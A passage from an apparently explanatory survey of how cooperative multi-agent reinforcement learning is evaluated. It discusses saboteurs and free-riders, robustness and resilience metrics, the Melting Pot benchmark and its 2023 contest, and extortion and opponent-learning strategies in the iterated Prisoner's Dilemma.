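The first bracket is how much the team loses without the member's work, and the second is how much harm the member does by acting. If the game can't run with a member missing, an agent that does nothing can take its place. A test with a member that acts at random then shows how much of the harm requires skill.

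Here is an invented example with two teams:

| Condition | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| All members loyal | 100 | 20 |
| One member absent | 75 | 19 |
| One member acting at random | 70 | 19 |
| One member sabotaging | 60 | 18 |
| Share of the loyal score kept under sabotage | 60% | 90% |

With a saboteur, Team A's score falls from 100 to 60 and Team B's from 20 to 18. A still scores three times as much as B does without a saboteur, although B looks far more robust by the ratio, keeping 90% of its score against A's 60%. B's absolute drop is also smaller, at 2 points against 40, but its score had little room to fall, perhaps because its members hardly work together even without a saboteur. Of A's 40-point drop, 25 points come from losing a worker and only 15 from the saboteur's actions.

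The loyal score needs a measure of spread as well as an average, because teams also fail without interference. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) looked for starting positions from which undisturbed teams do badly. One of their definitions of failure is an episode return more than two standard deviations below the team's undisturbed average. An evaluator could count such failures with and without the saboteur, to avoid blaming it for failures that happen without it.

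The last thing to report is what happens after the disturbance ends.

### Robustness and resilience

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat recovery as a separate property. They define robustness as the expected return while a disturbance *u* continues, and resilience as the expected return after it stops:

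$$J_{\text{robust}}=\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\qquad J_{\text{resilience}}=\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here ρ₀ is the usual distribution of starting states, and ρᵤ is the distribution of states the team is in after the disturbance. For example, a pair of robot hands is robust without being resilient if it can keep hold of a cup despite noisy sensors but can't pick the cup up again after dropping it.

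In their experiments, the recovery test starts from whatever state each team reached under attack. A team that resisted the attack well starts its recovery from a better position, so its resilience score partly measures robustness. Starting every team from the same set of damaged states would separate resilience from robustness. A return also doesn't show how fast a team recovers, which an evaluator could measure as the number of steps until the reward per step is back to normal.

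The study covers 18 simulated tasks: six with pairs of robot hands, six with swarms of quadcopters, three in traffic control and three in controlling the voltage of a power grid. Li and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO, and varied 15 training settings one at a time, with five random seeds each. They then applied 13 disturbances, of which six corrupted observations, six altered actions and one changed physical properties such as mass. The observation and action disturbances were random, greedy or learned, and affected either all agents weakly or one agent more strongly.

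Each trained team accounts for 27 of the 82,620 reported experiments (one undisturbed test, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience), so the study covers 3,060 trained teams, which is still a large number. Even the stronger attacks on one agent's actions gave the hostile policy a weight of only 0.2, so the study tests a partly unreliable member rather than a fully hostile one.

Teams that did well undisturbed also tended to do well under mild disturbances. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances got more damaging, so a good undisturbed score is a poor guide to how a team will cope with a severe attack. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's result to the random noise it adds to its actions throughout training.

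They conclude that robustness doesn't carry over between observations, actions and the environment, or between attacks on one agent and attacks on all. They call these kinds of robustness "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that the correlations are lower across kinds than within them. The evidence is weaker for the comparison between attacking one agent and attacking all. Its p-value is just below 0.05, and its degrees of freedom imply 144 correlations, although the 12 disturbances form only 66 distinct pairs. The analysis seems to have counted pairs twice, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. Testing both kinds of attack is still sensible, since nothing here suggests that one can replace the other.

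Choosing the best training settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These figures probably overstate the gains, because the researchers picked the settings that scored best on the same three measures, which favours lucky runs, as picking the best of five attackers did. One of the recommended settings, early stopping, saves whichever version of a team scores highest on the three measures combined, so it was almost certain to raise those scores. Better evidence is that the settings chosen for the ordinary algorithms also improved a separate defence called ERNIE, raising its robustness by 65.83%. But all of these gains are percentages of the default settings' scores, so weak defaults would inflate them.

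### MARTA and the size of a percentage

MARTA, a method for training teams to withstand faults, shows the same problem with actual figures. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) add two learners to the team's training. The Switcher decides at each step whether a member should malfunction and which one, and the Adversary chooses the faulty member's action. The Switcher is rewarded when the team does badly but penalized for every fault, so it learns to cause faults when they do the most damage, such as when cars meet at a junction, while the team learns to cope with them.

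In the tests, a member malfunctioned with a fixed probability at each step, between 0.1 and 0.6 depending on the task. When it malfunctioned, it took either a random action or one close to the worst available. The table gives some of the returns under these faults, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows each gain divided by its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations.

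| Task and base algorithm | Without MARTA | With MARTA | Reported gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic junction, VDN | −40.1 | −24.9 | 37.8% | 11 |
| Pursuit game, QMIX | 395.3 | 479.8 | 21.4% | 4.9 |
| Food gathering, QMIX | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% | 1.8 |
| StarCraft, three marines, QMIX | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% | 3.2 |
| StarCraft, three marines, VDN | 2.57 | 5.57 | 116.7% | 1.4 |

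The largest percentage gain in the table, which Mguni and colleagues quote in their abstract, has the weakest support. A gain of 3 points more than doubles the VDN teams' average score of 2.57, but with a standard deviation of 3.14, it could easily be chance. The 21.4% gain in the pursuit game is much more convincing.

In food gathering, MARTA raised QMIX's return to 0.94, but VDN reached the same return without MARTA, even though faults were twice as frequent. Changing the base algorithm would therefore have helped at least as much. In the traffic game, returns are negative, so the percentage gain depends on where the designers set zero. Adding 100 points to every episode's return would make the same 15.2-point improvement a gain of 25%.

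These returns all come from tests with faults, so they show that MARTA's teams did better than the others but not how much the faults reduced their performance. The faults also last one step at a time, so the tests are evidence about breakdowns, not about a member that works against the team all game. MARTA did about as well as EIR, an earlier method for coping with a bad teammate, when the same member was at risk in training and testing. It did better than EIR in all four environments when any member could fail during the test.

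### When the attacker can always force zero

One way to test a team against a member that is hostile all game is to train a saboteur to minimise the team's return. In a shared-reward game, a low return may not reveal a mistake by the other members, because the saboteur may only have to stop working. If two cooks must both help to make a soup and one refuses, the score is zero however good the other cook is. The method works in a zero-sum game, where an attacker that beats the victim has found a mistake in the victim's play.

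Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the attacker also destroys its own reward. They attacked seven victims in a game in which two players earn a point by meeting with coins of the same colour. By the end of training, the victims' scores ranged from 0 to 0.98. The ordinary attacker held all seven to 0 by collecting no coins, so good and useless victims got the same score in the test.

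A small game like one of theirs makes the problem clear. Both players receive the number in the table:

| Victim plays | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An attacker plays E, and the victim gets −1 whatever it does. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner:

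$$\min_{\pi_a}U_v(\pi_v,\pi_a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_a\in\text{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some partner }\pi'$$

E is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. C is the best response to A, and D to B. A victim that always plays A now gets 0 in the worst case, when its partner plays D. A victim that picks A or B with equal probability gets 0.5 against either reply. The test can rank the two victims again, and it shows how the first one could improve. In a zero-sum game the rule changes nothing, because the most damaging attacker is already a best response to the victim.

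To find such an attacker in a large game, their method, rational policy gradient, adds a third policy called a manipulator. The attacker trains mainly with the manipulator and is trained only to maximize its own reward. The manipulator is trained to make the attacker do badly with the victim. It can't choose the attacker's actions, so it must play in ways that lead the attacker to learn habits that clash with the victim's. At each update, the method calculates how a change in the manipulator's play would alter the attacker's next learning step. The attacker also trains a little with the victim, so that it doesn't fail just because the victim's play is unfamiliar. After training, only the attacker is needed.

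The researchers tried this on a policy for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the "cramped room" layout, the policy scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the attacker. The policy had learned to pass its partner clockwise, and the attacker had learned to go anticlockwise. Either habit works well with a partner that shares it, but here each cook waited for the other to get out of the way.

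The drop from 240 to 4.6 is therefore a worst case of cross-play, not a measure of sabotage. It shows that an honest, competent partner with a different habit can bring this policy almost to a halt, which matters more for most uses than a cook's ability to block the plates. But the result covers only one policy in one layout and doesn't show how often a partner would have such a habit.

The rule can also allow sabotage. If the imagined partner stands in front of the plates all game, nobody can score, so every policy earns zero with that partner. Every policy is then a best response to it, including one that sabotages. The attacker's practice with the victim probably steers it away from this in Overcooked, but the definition doesn't rule it out. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that their method converges to truly rational policies.

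Their attacks can also miss weaknesses. In the coin game, a victim trained by self-play scored 0.96 against the basic attack, almost the same as in training, but only 0.16 against a second version. The second version rewards the attacker for how much better another learning partner does with it than the victim does, so the attacker gains nothing by making the game unwinnable. As in poker, an evaluator should run both attacks and keep the lower victim score.

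The ordinary saboteur is still worth testing in teams that can manage without one member. A team of eight marines can win a battle with only seven, so if it loses when one of them is a saboteur, the loss may reveal something about the other seven. Testing the team with one member absent shows whether it can manage. If it scores zero in that test, a sabotage test can't add anything.

### A free-rider in a team of six

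A selfish member wants the team to succeed, as long as it gets most of the benefit. In *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), six agents share a resource that arrives one unit at a time for 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims the unit or yields. A single claimer gets all of it. If several claim, a fraction *c* is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

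A free-rider can take everything from teammates that always yield. If one teammate also claims the resource, it gets (1 − *c*)/2 instead of nothing, and the free-rider's share falls from 1 to the same amount. The team can therefore fight back, but fighting wastes part of the resource, so it should fight only when somebody is free-riding. Savcı trained a policy called CAN to judge whether anyone is, based on how often each agent had claimed.

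The study measures success with a free-ride ratio, the free-riders' share of everything delivered divided by their share of the team:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}u_i\,/\,\sum_{i}u_i}{n_D/N}$$

Here *D* is the set of free-riders, *n*_D is the number of free-riders, *N* is the size of the team and *u*ᵢ is what agent *i* collected. A ratio of 1 means a fair share. A lone free-rider that takes everything from a team of six has a ratio of 6. The table gives results for new free-riders trained against frozen CAN teams, averaged over five seeds. Free-riders in a group shared one policy and trained to maximise their combined take.

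| Free-riders | Highest possible ratio | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.7 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| Two | 3 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Three | 2 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A lone free-rider gained most at every level of waste. Savcı explains that when more members free-ride, fewer are left to exploit. But the ratio measures the gain per free-rider, and its ceiling falls as the number of free-riders grows. At *c* = 0.3, one free-rider took 20.3% of the resource, 3.7 percentage points more than a fair share. Two together exceeded their fair share by 3.7 points, and three by 3.5. The loyal members therefore lost about the same share in total each time, but more free-riders divided it. Larger groups of free-riders clearly took less from the loyal members in total only at higher levels of waste.

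The ratio also doesn't measure how much of the resource goes to waste. Suppose two free-riders always claim at *c* = 0.9 and the other four agents always yield. The free-riders receive everything that is delivered, so their ratio is 3, the maximum. Yet each collects only 0.05 units a step, less than the 0.17 it would get from fair sharing. A perfect ratio of 1.0 can also come with heavy waste. Teams trained with SOTO, a method meant to produce fair policies, held a lone free-rider to 1.0 by learning to claim all the time, which wasted 90% of the resource at *c* = 0.9. In the main experiments, CAN delivered 96% at the same *c* with free-riders present. The coalition results don't include delivery figures, so their ratios near 1.0 could reflect either fair sharing or wasteful conflict.

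There is good reason to doubt that the small gains in the table would hold elsewhere. In the main experiments at *c* = 0.9, the trained free-rider learned to hold back until the last quarter of the game, when the team had little time left to punish it, and reached a ratio of only 1.20. A simple script that always claims, regardless of punishment, reached 3.93, so the trained free-rider was far from a best response. The coalition results come only from trained free-riders, so they may also understate the damage.

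CAN also struggled in larger teams. When Savcı moved the six-agent policy to teams of 24, a lone free-rider reached a ratio of 8.8 at *c* = 0.9, which is more than a third of the resource. One claimer among 24 is harder to notice, so the team reacted later. When one in every six members was a free-rider, the policy coped about as well as before or better. Under a rule that gives a contested unit to the richest claimer, a poor agent gains nothing by fighting back, and the lone free-rider's ratio rose to about 5.5.

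The finding that the gain per free-rider is highest when there is only one probably also applies to other games where free-riders compete for one limited surplus and the rest can spot them and fight back. It is much less likely to apply where a coalition can do something no member can do alone, as the two teammates can in the bit game. Savcı's loyal agents also share a single policy, so the results are weak evidence about groups of strangers with mixed motives, such as those in Melting Pot.

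## Melting Pot and unfamiliar co-players

An agent that leaves its training group may meet free-riders, generous players, players who return favours, and players with different habits. Melting Pot, a collection of games and tests from DeepMind, measures how well agents cope with such unfamiliar players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and over 250 tests.

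Researchers can train a population of agents in a game for as long as they like and by any method. For a test, called a scenario, the evaluator fills some of the seats with agents from that population, the focal players. Background players, whom the focal players have never met, take the other seats. Nobody's policy changes during the test. The focal players already know the map and the rules, so only the company is new. (*Social* novelty is the whole point here, whereas *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a newer benchmark, also has open-ended changes in the environment.)

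The score is the focal players' mean return. If *F* is the set of focal players and *m* is their number, it is

$$\bar R_F=\frac1m\sum_{i\in F}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

where *R*ᵢ is player *i*'s return. The background players' returns don't count. Agapiou and colleagues rejected the total return of all players as a general measure because it is always zero in a zero-sum game.

### Residents and visitors

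In resident mode, the focal players outnumber the background players. This mode tests whether the focal players keep behaving as they learned to in training when a few of their co-players are unfamiliar. For example, a group that has learned to keep a river clean may stop cleaning it if three newcomers never help.

In visitor mode, the focal players are the minority, and often there is only one. They have to work out how the majority behaves and adjust to it. If everyone else always chooses Bach over Stravinsky, a visitor who prefers Stravinsky still does best by choosing Bach. Visitor mode resembles the 1-against-6 test in Diplomacy, except that the designers chose the majority's behaviour to test a particular skill.

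Some scenarios split the seats evenly between the agents being tested and background players. Another kind, the "universalization" test, has no background players. Copies of a single agent fill every seat, which exposes groups that depend on a fixed division of labour. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE scored an average of 237.9 with their training partners, between 139 and 178 with background players, and 1.5 when all the players were copies of one agent.

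### One visitor among seven cooperators

Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix has eight players, who walk around collecting green tokens (cooperate) and red tokens (defect). When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing.

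The mix of tokens a player holds determines its move. With three red tokens and one green, it counts as defecting 75% of the time. Against a pure cooperator, it therefore earns 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75 points, and the cooperator earns 0.75. The player with the lower payoff then loses its tokens and sits out 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. The winner keeps its tokens and can look for another partner immediately. In a tie, the player who was hit sits out.

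In the first scenario, one focal player joins seven background players who nearly always cooperate, whatever the focal player does. Leibo and colleagues state that a rational focal player should exploit them by defecting. They tested OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents, and two general-purpose algorithms, A3C and V-MPO. Each algorithm had a selfish version and a "prosocial" one, in which the agents shared their rewards during training and so learned to raise the group's average.

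| Agent | Mean return with training partners | Return as the lone visitor |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 7.1 | 30.9 |
| OPRE | 7.1 | 28.2 |
| V-MPO | 7.3 | 21.3 |
| Prosocial A3C | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 22.8 | 5.5 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 18.6 | 6.0 |
| Random actions | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Exploiter | – | 55.7 |

The "exploiter" is a reference agent trained in this scenario to maximise its own return, so it approximates a best response to the seven cooperators. On Melting Pot's scale from 0 (the worst agent) to 1 (the best), selfish A3C scores 0.54 and prosocial A3C scores 0.07. The selfish agents had learned to defect, which earns a lot among cooperators but little when everyone does it.

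The prosocial visitors' poor results are less obvious to explain, since nobody in this scenario was trying to exploit them. At 3 points per encounter, 5.7 points is about two encounters an episode, compared with six or seven in training. The background players may have fired first, which would have given the visitor its 3 points and then removed it for 200 steps. The visitor had also trained to raise the average return of all eight players, while the test counts only its own.

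### Prosocial agents among defectors

When six prosocial A3C agents played the same game with two background players who always defected, their average fell from 20.0 to 6.3. Six selfish agents averaged 7.4. Two defectors thus eliminated the advantage of cooperation, probably because a defector who beats one cooperator can move straight to the next. When the two background players always cooperated, the prosocial agents averaged 13.7 and the selfish ones 10.7.

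Clean Up gave a different result. Its seven players earn points by eating apples, which stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. With three free-riders among the seven, all the selfish algorithms scored 0, while the prosocial versions scored 3.5 (A3C), 18.7 (OPRE) and 28.4 (V-MPO). The prosocial agents had some apples to eat because they cleaned the river even though the free-riders benefited too. The free-riders still reduced these agents' scores by 74% to 91% from their training scores.

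The exploiter for this scenario also scored 0, because it had trained only to maximize its own return. Its score is therefore a poor upper limit in games where a player has to do unrewarded work.

Du and colleagues distinguish altruism, which doesn't depend on what others do, from reciprocity, which does. Training agents with shared rewards produces altruism. To do well in both games, an agent would have to cooperate with those who cooperate and protect itself from the rest. The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma game have different colours, so an agent could in principle remember who had defected.

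### Training scores and test scores

High training scores did not reliably predict high test scores. In Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag earns a reward only if the partner does the same, prosocial OPRE averaged 41.6 in training and selfish OPRE averaged 29.5. As visitors among unfamiliar co-players that hunted hares, prosocial OPRE scored 2.4 and selfish OPRE scored 26.4.

An algorithm can also score poorly in training and well with unfamiliar co-players. In one cooking game, every algorithm scored 0 in training, yet A3C scored 211.7 when it joined three background cooks. A random agent scored 198.6 in the same position, so the background cooks had earned nearly all of A3C's score.

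Papers that use Melting Pot's games without its background players don't measure how agents perform with unfamiliar co-players. *CoDreamer* (2024) explicitly leaves out the test scenarios and gives each agent the sum of all agents' rewards, because it studies cooperation within a team. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 100 for its new method, 89.8 for MAPPO and 0 for COMA across three of the games. Its table lists results by game and not by background population, so it doesn't show how any of these algorithms would perform with different co-players. The scores also appear to be scaled so that the worst algorithm in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 100.

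Across all the tests in 2021, V-MPO did best, followed by OPRE and A3C. V-MPO's lead came from competitive games, and the three performed about equally in games with mixed motives. In the second version, ACB, a modified A3C, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the improvement over A3C mainly to PopArt, a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021 and A3C did not. They also suggest that the new scenarios may have been harder for OPRE. Chance may also have contributed to the change in ranking, since each algorithm was trained once per game for the first ranking and three times for the second.

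Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones overall, but they now did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games, where selfish agents had won most of the 2021 tests.

### What the average leaves out

A mean return doesn't show how the focal players divided the points or what happened to everyone else. Here is an invented example with four focal and four background players:

| Focal population | Focal returns | Focal mean | Background mean | Equality among focal players |
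|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Exploiters | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| One big winner | 37, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |

All three populations get the same Melting Pot score. The background mean separates the exploiters from the cooperators, and the equality index separates the population with one big winner from the other two.

Measuring harm requires a control, as it does with a saboteur in a team. Here the control is what the background players earn with different focal players. Suppose they average 8 when similar background players take the focal seats. Compared with that baseline, the cooperators raise the background players' return by 2 points and the exploiters lower it by 6.

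Leibo and colleagues took the equality index from earlier work by Perolat and colleagues (2017) and applied it to background players. For *m* players with returns *r*, counting negative returns as zero, it is

$$Q=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|r_i-r_j|}{2m\sum_i r_i}$$

They describe it as 0 when only one player earns anything, but the formula gives 1/*m* in that case, or 0.25 for four players. Values for groups of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

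Leibo and colleagues recommended extra measures of this kind in 2021 and tried them on their own agents. Background players usually earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. In the game Chicken, background players earned far more alongside prosocial agents, but their earnings were slightly less equal, perhaps because not all of them found a prosocial partner to exploit. The analysis left out resident mode, which has few background players to average over, so it couldn't detect a majority that mistreats a lone stranger.

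### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public contest in which 23 teams reached the final. The final ranked teams by mean focal return over 51 scenarios in four games. Eight teams beat the best of the earlier algorithms. The winning team's agents followed hand-written rules for each game instead of learned policies.

In one of the games, Territory: Rooms, players earn points by claiming walls and can permanently remove each other. The winning agents opened every episode with the same sequence of turns and beam shots. Any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a background player, so the agents tried to shoot it. A video from the contest shows two focal agents killing the only background player and dividing up the territory.

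Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered hand-written agents. They now recommend using several measures of welfare. They would also rank teams on each game separately, because the top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others.

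The background players were also more familiar to the teams than they should have been. Teams could study them in 22 public scenarios. For ten days, while teams could still change their agents, they also received scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, studied what the leading entries were good at. They used labels for the social demands of each scenario, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and estimated how well each entry coped with seven of them, along with a base rate for how well it did when a demand was absent. Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones did better on reciprocity and conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

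The base rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The model predicts a score by multiplying seven factors, one for each demand, and uses the base rate for every demand that a scenario lacks. In a scenario with one demand, six of the seven factors are the base rate. An entry that scores well everywhere therefore tends to get a high base rate, whether or not it can cooperate.

The organisers' next contest, in 2024, used agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest, in which entrants knew neither the situations nor the other players in advance. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

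### Who chooses the strangers

The designers decide how the background players behave, and that decision can determine which algorithm wins. The 2021 results for OPRE in Clean Up are an example:

| Background players | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE |
|---|---|---|
| Four who nearly always clean | 330.6 | 290.7 |
| Four who take turns, cleaning first | 181.3 | 122.5 |
| Four who take turns, eating first | 126.0 | 90.1 |
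| Three who never clean | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| One who cleans if another player does | 76.8 | 124.9 |
| Two who clean if two others do | 134.4 | 150.6 |

The trained agents are the same in every row. Selfish OPRE wins when the strangers clean without encouragement, and prosocial OPRE wins when they don't. Adding more generous strangers to the test set would therefore favour selfish training, while adding more free-riders would do the opposite.

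Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes to the overall score. They respond by keeping the collection open and growing. Anyone can add a background population by specifying a behaviour, training agents to produce it, and checking them in 10 to 30 episodes. They also expect the background players to improve as learning algorithms do. Agapiou and colleagues say their results are a rough guide to what standard methods achieve, not a final judgment of any algorithm.

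Adding scenarios addresses the complaint that the first set of unfamiliar co-players was too narrow. But it doesn't settle how much weight each kind of co-player should get, and every addition changes the average score. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing the score for each scenario, as Leibo and colleagues did, and by checking whether the ranking stays the same when they leave out one background population at a time.

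More scenarios of the same kind would not measure the worst case either. The designers trained the background players without access to the agents under test, so none had learned to exploit a particular agent's weaknesses. KataGo beat nearly everyone until researchers trained an opponent specifically against it, and an agent with a high Melting Pot score could have a similar weakness.

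## Opponents that adapt during play

Melting Pot's background players and the frozen victims in the robot contests keep the same policies throughout a test. When the opponent learns during the test, the result changes as the match goes on, so the average score depends on how fast the opponent learns, how long the match lasts and which player adapts to the other.

Researchers often study this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players meet for many rounds and can base each move on earlier ones. The usual payoffs per round are as follows, with the row player's first:

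| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Extortion

The game is symmetric and either player can always defect, so it might seem that neither can force an unequal split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved otherwise. A player X can use an extortion strategy, which makes X's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 a fixed multiple of the surplus of the opponent, Y:

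$$s_X-1=\chi\,(s_Y-1)$$

Here *s* is a player's average score per round in a long match, and χ is the extortion factor. X needs to remember only the previous round. One strategy with a factor of 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after X cooperated and Y defected
- 7/26 after X defected and Y cooperated
- 0 after both defected

Suppose Y always cooperates, and let *a* be the share of rounds in which X cooperates. In the long run,

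$$a=\tfrac{11}{13}\,a+\tfrac{7}{26}\,(1-a)$$

which gives *a* = 7/11. Y earns 3 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.91. X earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 3.73. Their surpluses are 0.91 and 2.73, so X's is three times Y's. The same calculation works for other opponents:

| Opponent | Extorter's score | Opponent's score | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
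| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | 4.08 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |

Y's best reply is to cooperate every time and accept the smaller share, even though mutual cooperation would give each player 3. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that improved its strategy in small steps against an extorter with a factor of 5. In every run, the scores rose to the maximum of 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for the opponent, though they did not prove that this always happens. They proved that Y can't escape the extortion by remembering more rounds or changing strategy quickly.

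Match length can determine whether extortion scores higher than mutual cooperation. Suppose Y defects for 50 rounds before it starts to cooperate. Over 100 rounds, an extorter with a factor of 3 averages about 2.4 per round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Over 1,000 rounds, it averages about 3.6. Extortion scores higher only if the match lasts longer than about 190 rounds, and a slower learner would raise that threshold.

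Giving in is Y's best reply only if X never changes. If X is also adapting, Y can keep defecting, which hurts both players, until X lowers the factor. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing achieves nothing if X has stopped adapting. Freezing X's policy for a test can therefore help X, although freezing the robots' policies made them easier to attack.

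Results with human players are consistent with this. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) paired people with computer players that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. Extortion earned more when the match was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, perhaps because they saw no point in holding out against a program.

Two extorters with fixed strategies score badly against each other. Each one's surplus would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both end up defecting and score 1 point each.

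### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, brought the idea of influencing an opponent's learning into deep reinforcement learning. An ordinary "naive" learner improves its return against the opponent's current policy. Their method, LOLA, improves the return it expects after the opponent's next learning step. Player 1 changes its weights in the direction

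$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

where θ stands for a player's weights, *V* for its expected return and η for the size of the opponent's learning step. The first term is ordinary learning. The second captures how player 1's policy alters the opponent's next step, and how that step affects player 1's return.

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, with 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim. The scores after learning were:

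| Pairing | First player | Second player | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 | −3.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2.82 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 | −2.08 |

The naive learner scored 0.45 points more against LOLA than against another naive learner, and LOLA outscored it by 0.26 points. Both players therefore benefited. Readers need the full set of scores to see this, because the 0.26-point gap alone might look like exploitation.

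LOLA's results depend on the information it has about the opponent. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA models the opponent as a naive learner with an assumed learning rate, so it is inconsistent against any other kind of learner. The basic version also needs access to the opponent's weights. In Coin Game, a small grid game in which a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate the opponent's policy from its moves.

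Later methods dropped the explicit model of the opponent. According to *AI Finds A Way*, agents trained with M-FOS, one of these methods, discovered extortion on their own.

### Co-player inference

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without a special mechanism for influencing an opponent's learning. Their agents use a network with a memory of the whole 100-round episode. Because the network responds to everything the opponent has done so far, an agent can be an adapting opponent even though its weights don't change during an episode.

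Mutual cooperation pays 1 each in their version of the game and mutual defection pays 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim −1. The researchers took the process apart in three steps:

1. They trained an agent against opponents with random strategies that depended only on the previous round. It learned to work out which strategy it faced and to switch to the best response within the episode.
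2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing in a way that made cooperation its best response and then taking the larger share.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative within an episode, and further training strengthened the change.

This is the opposite of what happens to two fixed extorters, because each of these agents still responds to pressure from the other.

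In the full experiment, agents played half their episodes against random strategies and half against another learning agent, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried, the standard A2C and the new PPI.

Two controls support the explanation. Agents trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. So did agents that were told their opponent's identity at the start of each episode, including the exact strategy of any random opponent. These agents did not need to infer anything from the opponent's moves, so they presumably never developed the responsiveness that makes extortion possible. For PPI, however, the first control also replaced the network's pretraining data, so the missing opponents were not the only difference. The main comparison used ten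 random seeds.

The separate steps were less reliable than the full experiment. The extorter earned about 0.9 points a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. The PPI extorter took the larger share but still earned less than it would have through mutual cooperation. In the last step, A2C pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which an evaluator who stopped early would have missed.

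### The same opponent, fixed and adapting

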